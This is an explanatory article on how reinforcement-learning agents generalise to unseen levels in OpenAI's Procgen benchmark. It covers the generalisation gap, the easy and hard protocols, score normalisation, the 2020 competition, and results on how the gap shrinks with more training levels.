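# Generalisation to unseen levels in Procgen and similar reinforcement-learning benchmarks

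## Training levels, test levels and the generalisation gap

Procgen is a suite of 16 small video games that researchers use to test whether a program that has learned to play some levels of a game can also play others. OpenAI released it in December 2019. Each level is a playable instance of a game that a generator program builds from a number, a technique known as procedural generation. Researchers train the learning program on a fixed set of levels and then measure its score on levels not used in training. The score is usually lower on the new levels, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. Researchers use the gap to measure overfitting, where the program has adapted more to its training levels than to the game.

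### Agents, episodes and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its only feedback. The game is the agent's environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in Procgen is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and chooses one of 15 actions. The game then advances one step and returns a reward and the next image.

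An episode is one run of play from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. In CoinRun, the oldest Procgen game, the character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond a series of obstacles. The episode ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so the mean return over many episodes depends entirely on how often the agent reaches it.

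An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Given an image, the policy assigns a probability to each action, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The agent is not told which action was correct. It must work out good behaviour from the rewards and from how the environment responds (Lyle, 2022, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*).

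*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard learning algorithm on Procgen. PPO trains a policy network, which turns an image into action probabilities, and a value network, which predicts the return still to come. The two networks often share most of their layers. In each training cycle, the current policy plays several copies of the game at once for a fixed number of steps. For each action, PPO then estimates an advantage $A$, which is how much better the outcome was than the value network predicted. It goes over this batch of play several times, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage, lowering the probability of the others and correcting the value network. The new policy then collects fresh play for the next cycle.

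A single batch is thin evidence, and a large change based on it can wreck a policy. PPO therefore maximises the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $r$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" cuts $r$ off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had probability 0.30 and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.36. The limit matters a good deal in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where 0 stood for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any such restraint.

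### From seeds to a formal gap

A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. The Procgen generators use such sequences to make their choices, including the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, so the seed determines the level. It also determines how the level reacts, so the same actions on the same seed lead to the same result. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) note in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that the games are deterministic, and that even in Chaser, where enemies seem to move at random, their decisions depend on the level seed.

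CoinRun has $2^{32}$ level seeds, about 4.3 billion. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained one agent on a newly drawn seed in every episode. It encountered roughly 2 million levels during training, fewer than one in two thousand of those available.

This makes it possible to define the gap exactly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats each game as a collection of tasks, with the seed selecting the task. Write $R(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the level with seed $c$, $C_{\text{train}}$ for the set of $n$ training seeds, and $p$ for the generator's distribution over all seeds. Then

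$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c \,\in\, C_{\text{train}}} R(\pi, c)\; -\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\big[R(\pi, c)\big].$$

The first term is the mean return on the training levels, and the second is the mean return over all the levels the generator can produce. Nobody can play billions of levels, so researchers estimate the second term from a sample of held-out levels, which come from the same generator but were not used in training. For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues averaged 10,000 episodes for each data point. The full distribution also includes the training levels, but a few hundred levels among billions have a negligible effect on the average.

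The test is also zero-shot, meaning that the agent's networks stay fixed on the held-out levels. If the agent kept learning, the test return would depend on both the skill it brought from the training levels and how quickly it learns new ones.

The gap alone does not show how well an agent plays new levels. An agent that acts at random has a gap close to zero because it does about equally badly on all levels. An agent with a return of 9 on training levels and 7 on held-out levels has a larger gap than an agent with 5 on both, but it plays new levels better. For this reason, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the test return as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

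### What changes from supervised learning

The definition comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them. The gap there is test error minus training error. (In reinforcement learning it is training return minus test return, because agents maximise return, whereas supervised learners minimise error.) Researchers in supervised learning usually assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and the learner has no influence on which examples it gets.

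An agent's behaviour affects which images it trains on, so two agents with identical training seeds can learn from rather different data. If an agent keeps falling into the first pit of a CoinRun level, it gathers thousands of images of the opening stretch and none of the coin. Once it clears the pit, it starts to collect images of new scenery. Lyle points out that as an agent's policy improves, the distribution of situations it visits changes, and so do the values its network is trained to predict.

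The images are also not independent of one another. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and all the frames from one level share its layout. The CoinRun experiments ran for 256 million time steps, and OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives an average episode length of 100 steps. That makes about 2.56 million episodes, so an agent with 100 training levels plays each one about 25,600 times. The agent sees a vast number of images but only 100 independent draws from the generator. The number of levels is therefore a closer counterpart to the size of a supervised training set than the number of images is, and Lyle observes that it is typically orders of magnitude smaller.

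### How Atari scores hid memorisation

For years, few researchers measured generalisation to unseen levels. The usual test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of about 60 Atari 2600 games, and researchers reported an agent's score on the same game it had trained on. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent can score well on such a test by repeating a memorised series of actions, without using the screen at all. This is possible because the console has no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state and a given series of actions always has the same outcome.

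An algorithm called the Brute does roughly this. It records the action sequences it has tried, replays the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a remedy. With a probability of 25%, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With this change, the Brute's average score on the game Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308. The score of the deep Q-network, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen image, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

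Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adding a little randomness is not enough to tell whether a neural network has learned a skill or memorised its training levels. They trained agents on generated mazes containing objects with positive and negative rewards, used separate pools of seeds for training and testing, and scaled every maze so that the best possible return was 2.1. In a second version, they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, with the flips fixed by the maze's seed. Learning the rewards in one of these mazes does not help an agent in another, so a high training return can only come from memorising individual mazes.

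| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards: training return | Ordinary rewards: test return | Random signs: training return | Random signs: test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The figures are for the simplest type of maze, averaged over the top three agents in each condition. With ordinary rewards, every group of agents had a perfect training return, so training return did not distinguish the agents that could handle new mazes from those that could not. In the random-sign columns, the networks fitted a thousand arbitrary mazes almost perfectly, which shows how much they could memorise.

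Zhang and colleagues then tested whether sticky actions could detect memorisation. Agents trained on 10 mazes kept high scores on those mazes under sticky actions, as did agents trained on 10,000. A repeated action moves the agent only slightly off its usual path, and the networks coped with such small deviations without any special training. The Brute fails this test because it depends on an exact sequence of actions. A network can memorise a maze without relying on an exact sequence and still fail in a new maze, so Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test sets even for games that already contain randomness.

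*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports equally severe failures in arcade games. In its version of Zelda, the player must fetch a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. Agents trained on one hand-designed level averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four. On three of those four, they did worse than random play. The researchers then used a generator to supply a new level for every episode. After 100 million steps on levels of the highest difficulty, agents averaged 4.38 out of a possible 6.87 on a separate set of generated levels, where random play averaged 0.22. They still scored much lower on the five hand-designed levels, where their best average was 2.49, so the improvement was largely limited to the kind of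 level the generator made.

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) complained that the field tended to "train on the test set". They took 58 levels from three commercial *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and set 11 aside for testing. An agent could practise on each test level for a million time steps, and its score was the average over that practice, so the test was not zero-shot. PPO agents that had first trained on the other 47 levels scored 3,128, against 1,489 for PPO agents starting from scratch, so some skill carried over. People with two hours of practice on the training levels scored 7,438. The team also tracked zero-shot return, which hardly rose after the first few million steps of a training run that took hundreds of millions.

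A public contest on this benchmark drew 923 registered teams. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the winner scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000 on 11 newly made levels. The second-placed team scored 4,446 without using the training levels to prepare its agent. It had instead tuned an existing algorithm to learn quickly from scratch. When agents may practise on the test levels, it is hard to prevent entries from scoring well without generalising from the training levels.

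### Why OpenAI built CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues recall that agents struggled to generalise from Sonic's 47 training levels and that progress was hard to measure. Researchers could not use Sonic to test whether 500 or 5,000 levels would be enough. CoinRun removed that limit by generating its levels, and its test was zero-shot. Its designers deliberately made it much simpler than Sonic so that existing algorithms could learn to play nearly all its levels well, given enough training levels. A poor score on held-out levels therefore points to overfitting rather than a game that is too hard for the algorithm. In the first experiments, agents overfitted even with thousands of training levels.

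CoinRun was a single game, with one style of obstacle and one goal. In *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post announcing the larger suite, OpenAI acknowledged that CoinRun was probably not representative of everything reinforcement-learning agents have to face. OpenAI wanted the variety of the Atari collection and new levels within each game, so it added 15 games, each with its own level generator.

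Cobbe and colleagues also used the new suite to test whether agents trained as they are on Atari learn skills that generalise. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in an Atari game. Each episode began at the first level, success led to the next one, and any failure ended the episode. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves seemed to show steady progress. But when the researchers tested the same agents on randomly chosen sequences, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

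## The Procgen games and the easy and hard test protocols

In the standard Procgen test, each episode starts on a randomly drawn level. The score depends on the game, the setting (easy or hard), the number of training levels and the length of training. Researchers rescale each game's return with fixed constants to combine the results from all 16 games into one score.

### The sixteen games

CoinRun, Climber, Jumper and Ninja are platformers, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. In Maze, Heist, Chaser, Miner and CaveFlyer, the player mainly has to find a way through corridors, dirt or caves. In StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder and Dodgeball, the player tries to hit targets, usually while dodging return fire. The remaining three games depend on careful movement. The player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones in BigFish, collects fruit in FruitBot, and crosses a busy road and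 a river in Leaper.

The generator varies different things in each game. In CoinRun, it chooses the number and types of platform sections, then places crates and obstacles such as saws, pacing enemies and chasms.

In Maze the player is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese. The generator first picks a size between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25, with every size equally likely. It then carves the corridors with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with walls between all neighbouring cells and removes them in random order, skipping any wall whose two sides are already connected. The result has exactly one route between any two cells.

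StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter whose generator uses the seed to set when each enemy or obstacle appears and what type it is. There are fast and slow enemies, gun turrets, meteors that block the way and clouds that hide part of the view. But the enemies fire directly at the player, so the paths of their shots depend on where the agent has steered its ship.

The generator has a larger pool of artwork and backgrounds to choose from in some games than in others.

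Every game gives the agent a 64-by-64-pixel RGB image. Some games keep the character at the centre of the image, while others show the whole level. The baseline agents see only the current frame, which does not show how fast anything is moving, but Cobbe and colleagues found that adding earlier frames made little difference. The original CoinRun, used in the 2019 experiments, painted the character's velocity onto the image. The Procgen version leaves this out by default, which makes the game significantly harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

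All the games also share the same 15 actions. Each action is either a combination of arrow keys or one of six other keys whose effect depends on the game. Many are redundant in a given game. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found between 4 and 11 actions with distinct effects in each of the eight games examined. In Miner, for example, the three leftward actions all do the same thing.

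A few levels are faulty. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of levels in each game were solvable, but OpenAI's later documentation lists a bug in Jumper that ends about 7% of levels after a single action, nearly always with no reward. Even a perfect Jumper agent would therefore average about 9.3 out of 10. OpenAI has left the known bugs in place so that new results remain comparable with published ones.

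### A test run, step by step

The options `start_level` and `num_levels` define a set of levels. The first is the lowest seed, and the second is the number of seeds, with 0 meaning no limit. For the easy test on StarPilot, a researcher sets `start_level` to 0 and `num_levels` to 200, which allows seeds 0 to 199. The researcher must also set `distribution_mode` to "easy", because the default is "hard".

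In the baseline configuration for the easy setting, PPO trains by playing 64 copies of the game at once for 256 steps each, which yields a batch of 16,384 steps. When an episode ends, that copy of the game loads another of the 200 levels. PPO goes over the batch three times to adjust the networks, then collects a new one. A run of 25 million steps takes about 1,526 of these cycles.

After training, the researcher freezes the networks and opens new copies of the game with different seeds. Setting `num_levels` to 0 draws test levels from the full distribution. Setting `start_level` to 1000 and `num_levels` to 100 gives seeds 1000 to 1099, none of which the agent has trained on. The frozen agent then plays many episodes on both the training and test levels, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two mean returns.

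Many researchers test the agent while it is still training, and OpenAI's training code can do this. For OpenAI's generalisation experiments, half of the worker processes play the training levels and the other half play test levels with the current policy. The learning algorithm does not use the test workers' experience, so the agent never trains on the test levels.

The reported test return is then a running average over recent episodes, played by several successive versions of the policy. Keshari checked the released code of twelve Procgen projects and found this practice in six, including the original benchmark. All six calculate the training return with a matching running average, so the two returns compared in the generalisation gap are measured the same way. However, the reported test return does not describe any single finished agent, and Keshari did not measure how much it differs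 from the result of testing one.

### What "easy" and "hard" mean

Cobbe and colleagues introduced the easy setting for researchers with limited computing power, and recommend 200 training levels and 25 million steps for it. For the hard setting, they use 500 levels and 200 million steps. They test on the full distribution of levels in both settings. With their version of PPO, an easy run takes about 3 hours on a GPU and a hard run about 24, and a full study needs several runs of each game.

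These numbers are partly conventions. Cobbe and colleagues call the 200 million steps arbitrary and took the figure from Atari research. They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalise near that point, and because training on many different set sizes takes too much computation to do routinely. Their generalisation test does not formally limit the length of training.

The agent also gets more practice on each training level in the hard setting, where it averages 400,000 steps per level, compared with 125,000 in the easy setting. Differences between easy and hard results can therefore come from the amount of practice as well as from the levels themselves.

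"Easy" and "hard" describe the distribution from which the generator draws levels, and individual levels vary widely in difficulty under both settings. In Maze, a hard run can include a tiny maze that takes a few moves to solve, and an easy run can include one that takes far longer. A few levels are therefore weak evidence about either setting, and an agent that fails on one easy level may still solve some hard ones.

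Some games have additional modes. Eight have an exploration mode, which uses a single hand-picked level where random play almost never finds a reward. PPO's mean return in this mode was 0 in all eight games after 200 million steps. Because the mode has only one level, it tests whether an agent can find the reward and does not measure generalisation.

### Putting the games on one scale

A return of 9 is close to perfect in CoinRun and poor in StarPilot. To average across games, Cobbe and colleagues convert each return $R$ to a normalised score:

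$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The constants are different for each game and setting. Cobbe and colleagues give these values:

| Game | Main aim | Easy: $R_{\min}$, $R_{\max}$ | Hard: $R_{\min}$, $R_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish | 1, 40 | 0, 40 |
| BossFight | Destroy a large enemy ship | 0.5, 13 | 0.5, 13 |
| CaveFlyer | Fly through caves to the exit | 3.5, 12 | 2, 13.4 |
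| Chaser | Collect all the orbs in a maze | 0.5, 13 | 0.5, 14.2 |
| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | 2, 12.6 | 1, 12.6 |
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | 5, 10 | 5, 10 |
| Dodgeball | Hit all enemies with balls | 1.5, 19 | 1.5, 19 |
| FruitBot | Collect fruit, avoid other objects | −1.5, 32.4 | −0.5, 27.2 |
| Heist | Open locks and steal a gem | 3.5, 10 | 2, 10 |
| Jumper | Find the carrot | 3, 10 | 1, 10 |
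| Leaper | Cross the road and the river | 3, 10 | 1.5, 10 |
| Maze | Find the cheese | 5, 10 | 4, 10 |
| Miner | Collect diamonds, then leave | 1.5, 13 | 1.5, 20 |
| Ninja | Cross ledges to the mushroom | 3.5, 10 | 2, 10 |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships | 4.5, 30 | 3, 30 |
| StarPilot | Shoot enemies and survive | 2.5, 64 | 1.5, 35 |

Cobbe and colleagues set $R_{\min}$ by training an agent with its observations masked out. This agent cannot react to the level, but it can learn behaviour that often earns reward, such as moving right and jumping. Its return of 5 in CoinRun means it reaches the coin in about half the levels without seeing them. FruitBot's minimum is negative because hitting the wrong object subtracts more reward than a piece of fruit adds.

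Some later papers, such as *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025), a study of image encoders, describe $R_{\min}$ as the score of a random agent. A random agent usually scores lower, since it has not learned even the habits an agent can learn without seeing the game. Keshari measured a random agent's return in easy CoinRun as 3.28, which is −0.34 on the normalised scale.

The upper constant comes from one of three methods. For 11 games, it is the highest possible reward, which is simple to work out from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the maximum reward available in each. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious maximum in practice, so they used the score of PPO after 8 billion steps, 40 times the length of a standard hard run, with batches eight times the usual size. The resulting agents looked close to optimal,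 but a better agent could still get a normalised score above 1 in these two games.

Normalisation can change which game has the larger gap between training and held-out levels. Suppose an agent in easy CoinRun averages 9 on its training levels and 8 on held-out levels. Its normalised scores are 0.80 and 0.60, a gap of 0.20. Suppose an agent in easy StarPilot averages 40 and 30. Its raw gap is ten times as large, but its normalised scores are 0.61 and 0.45, a gap of only 0.16.

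When one score is subtracted from the other, $R_{\min}$ cancels in the numerator:

$$\text{Normalised gap} = \frac{R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{test}}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The normalised gap therefore depends on the width of a game's range. CoinRun and Heist both give a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent's success rate is ten percentage points lower on held-out levels, the normalised gap is 0.20 in easy CoinRun but 0.15 in easy Heist, because the blind agent scored higher in CoinRun, which makes that game's range narrower.

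The normalised score also depends on the difficulty setting. A StarPilot return of 30 gives a score of 0.45 with the easy constants and 0.85 with the hard ones, so applying the hard constants to an easy-mode result would make a middling agent look much stronger than it is.

### The 2020 competition

In 2020, the contest platform AIcrowd hosted a Procgen competition for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people from 44 countries registered. Entrants submitted training code instead of finished agents, and the organisers ran it themselves. Each training run was limited to 8 million steps, about a third of the number in the standard easy test, and to two hours on one graphics processor.

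The warm-up round used only CoinRun, and Round 1 used three public games and one hidden game. Neither round limited the number of training levels. Round 2 limited agents to 200 training levels per game and tested them on 1,000 randomly drawn levels from six public and four hidden games. In the contest forum thread *Several questions about the competition*, an organiser said that test levels would come from the easy distribution, with no limit on their number.

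The hidden games were called Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Entrants could not tune their methods on them, but each agent trained on a hidden game before the organisers tested it there. The hidden games thus tested whether a training method worked beyond the public suite, rather than whether an agent trained on one game could play another.

In the final, the organisers ran the ten best teams' code on all 20 games in two tracks. The generalisation track allowed 200 training levels per game, and the sample-efficiency track allowed unlimited levels. Both tracks kept the limit of 8 million steps. A team's result was its best mean normalised score from three trials. The table shows four of the teams and the organisers' baseline.

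| Entry | Base algorithm | Score with 200 training levels | Score with unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic policy gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Gamma | Phasic policy gradient | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| Joao Schapke | Policy-on policy-off policy optimisation | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

The Toyota Research Institute's team, TRI, won both tracks. Its algorithm, phasic policy gradient, extends PPO by partly separating policy training from value-function training, which lets it reuse more of its data. The team also shifted the training images at random, rescaled the rewards and penalised the agent for doing nothing. Mohanty and colleagues write that the top two teams for generalisation both used this algorithm, but their results place MSRL, which used PPO, second and Gamma fifth.

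MSRL's team kept the PPO algorithm, tuned its settings and network size, and added a penalty on large network weights. With 200 levels, the team scored more than two and a half times as much as the baseline. If a researcher compares a carefully tuned new method with an untuned PPO baseline, much of the improvement may come from the tuning.

The rankings also changed with the number of training levels. Schapke came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200, while MSRL went from seventh to second. Learning quickly from a constant stream of new levels and learning well from a small fixed set are evidently different skills. However, teams could enter different code in each track, which makes the comparison less clear.

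The difference between the two score columns shows how much a team's score fell when it had only 200 levels to learn from. It is not the generalisation gap, because both scores come from randomly drawn test levels. TRI's score fell by 0.16 and the baseline's by 0.17, even though TRI's score with 200 levels was three times the baseline's.

### How later studies changed the protocol

Since then, researchers have often said that they follow the Procgen protocol but changed part of it. Trumpp and colleagues trained hard-setting agents on 1,000 levels for 100 million steps and cited Cobbe and colleagues for the recommendation, although the original protocol uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. Their agents therefore had twice as many levels and a quarter as many training steps per level. Their comparison between encoders is still fair because both trained under the same conditions, but comparing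 their scores with the 2019 hard results is not, since extra levels alone can raise the held-out score.

Even with the same training set, studies use different test levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the easy recommendation for training and tests on a set of unseen levels. Keshari uses 100 held-out levels starting at seed 1000. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), a study of value networks, gives its agents 100 easy and 100 hard levels and scores them on the same 200 levels.

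| Study | Setting | Training levels | Training steps | Steps per level | Levels used for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Easy | 200 | 25 million | 125,000 | Full distribution |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Hard | 500 | 200 million | 400,000 | Full distribution |
| Mohanty and colleagues, generalisation track | Easy | 200 | 8 million | 40,000 | 1,000 drawn at random |
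| Trumpp and colleagues | Hard | 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000 | Full distribution |
| Chen and colleagues | Easy | 200 | 25 million | 125,000 | Separate unseen levels |
| Keshari, main runs | Easy | 200 | 8 million | 40,000 | 100 held-out levels |
| *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* | Mixed | 200 | 25 million | 125,000 | The 200 training levels |

The number of test levels matters more than whether the test set excludes the training seeds. If an agent can solve 80% of all CoinRun levels and always fails on the rest, the standard error of its success rate on a random sample of 100 levels is four percentage points, or 0.08 on the normalised scale. With 2,500 levels, it falls to 0.016. Playing the same 100 levels again does not reduce this error. The error largely cancels when two agents play the same levels, but not when comparing figures from papers that used different levels.

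Studies also differ in how they combine scores across games. Cobbe and colleagues average the normalised scores, while Trumpp and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which averages the scores left after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. Chen and colleagues summarise the same test results in several ways. The PPO baseline has a mean of 0.33, a median of 0.38 and an interquartile mean of 0.27. Their own method scores 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39 on these measures, so it leads PPO by 0.07, 0.02 and 0.12 respectively.

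*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* uses "normalised" in another sense, dividing each return by the mean return of a baseline algorithm and reporting a percentage. A score of 100 there means that an agent matches the baseline on the training levels, whereas a score of 1 on the original scale means that it has reached the game's practical maximum.

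## How the gap depends on the number of training levels

The generalisation gap shrinks as agents train on more levels, but closing it can take thousands of them. The main evidence comes from experiments that OpenAI published between 2018 and 2020, first on CoinRun and two related games and then on the whole Procgen suite. With a few exceptions, studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that more levels help.

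### The CoinRun curve

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine CoinRun agents for 256 million steps each. Eight had fixed training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth played a new level in every episode. The team repeated the experiment five times with newly generated training sets, so the averages do not depend on a single choice of levels.

They did this with two choices of image encoder, the part of the network that turns the game image into numbers. Nature-CNN is small, with three layers, and IMPALA-CNN is deeper. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, with gaps calculated before rounding.

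| Training levels | Nature: training | Nature: held-out | Nature: gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: held-out | IMPALA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
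| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe Nature-CNN's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. With IMPALA-CNN, the gap was under two percentage points at 4,000 levels. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network as well as the game.

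The gap can narrow because scores on held-out levels rise or because scores on training levels fall. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the Nature-CNN gap fell by 31 points, with held-out scores rising by 21 points and training scores falling by 10. About a third of the narrowing therefore came from agents doing worse on their training levels. With IMPALA-CNN, nearly all of it came from better play on held-out levels.

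In Procgen's version of CoinRun, an agent that cannot see the screen reaches the coin about half the time, so a held-out score of 67% after training on 100 levels is only about 17 percentage points above that baseline.

Because the total number of steps was fixed, agents with more levels had less practice on each. An agent with 100 levels had 2.56 million steps per level, while an agent with 16,000 levels had 16,000 steps per level. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing more levels from the effect of repeating each one less often. But agents that hardly ever saw the same level twice did best on new levels, so repeating levels was not necessary for learning CoinRun.

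Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, found the same trend in CoinRun with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels, both at first and after 2 million steps of practice on each one. The study used only 20 held-out levels, so the trend is more reliable than the exact scores.

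### Platforms and mazes

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent explores a larger level with several coins, sometimes retracing its steps, while avoiding monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. In RandomMazes, the agent looks for the exit of a maze but sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around itself. Both games require memory, so they added an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one time step to the next.

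CoinRun-Platforms is much harder than CoinRun, and agents trained on it for 2 billion steps. The table shows the mean score per level over three runs.

| Training levels | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

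The gap had almost disappeared by 6,400 levels, but the held-out score kept rising from 11.4 to 15.9 as the researchers added more. An agent may therefore gain from more levels even when the gap is zero. These agents had also not finished learning, since with unlimited levels the score plateaued at about 20 after some 6 billion steps, three times the length of these runs.

In RandomMazes, agents needed far more levels to close the gap. After 256 million steps on 1,000 mazes, they solved 92% of the training mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 mazes, the figures were 99% and 87%. The gap fell below one percentage point only with 64,000 mazes.

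### All sixteen Procgen games

For the full suite, Cobbe and colleagues used training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in the hard setting. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on each set, with four runs per game. The agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. According to OpenAI's announcement of the suite, agents begin to generalise at 500 to 1,000 training levels.

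This is partly why the standard hard test uses 500 levels. The other reason is compute, since each training-set size takes about 1,536 GPU-hours for 16 games with four runs each. Using 500 levels also leaves room for better methods to show an improvement. In CoinRun, for example, the gap at 500 levels was 19 or 27 points, depending on the encoder. Cobbe and colleagues had also used 500 levels when they tested remedies for overfitting in CoinRun.

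At 500 levels, however, results differ widely between games. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, found no large gap in Chaser, Leaper or BossFight. In Maze and Heist, their trained PPO agents did about as well as random play. Cobbe and colleagues warn that some of the small gaps in their own results arose because agents scored poorly on both training and test levels. Wang and colleagues therefore left these five games out of their main experiments and chose six of the other eleven. In those six, PPO's performance often dropped at first as the number of training levels grew, which they took as a sign that agents had overfitted the smallest sets.

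Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found further signs of memorisation in the easy setting. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of Plunder and Maze. Agents trained on more levels had higher test scores but predicted their own future return less accurately. Raileanu and Fergus argue that accurate predictions often depend on recognising a particular level. In Ninja, for instance, two levels can look alike at the start except for their backgrounds, yet one takes twice as long to finish. An agent with few training levels can learn which background goes with the shorter level, which helps it predict the return but not play a new level.

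The number of levels needed to close the gap between training and test scores also depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The Procgen games in the study needed more than 10,000, which the paper attributes to the greater variety of their levels.

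### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, a program usually does worse on its training examples as their number grows, because it has more to fit. The Nature-CNN agents in CoinRun mostly followed this pattern. But in CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 and then rose to 16.0 as levels were added. In RandomMazes, it rose from 92% to about 99%. Cobbe and colleagues later found that in many Procgen games, training scores rose once the number of levels passed a certain point.

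Extra practice on each level cannot explain the rise, because agents with more training levels had less practice on each one. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on 1,600 levels had 1.25 million steps per level and scored 10.4. Agents trained on 409,600 levels scored 15.2 with fewer than 4,900 steps per level, in a game where one episode can last 1,000 steps. The difference in scores is several times the variation between runs.

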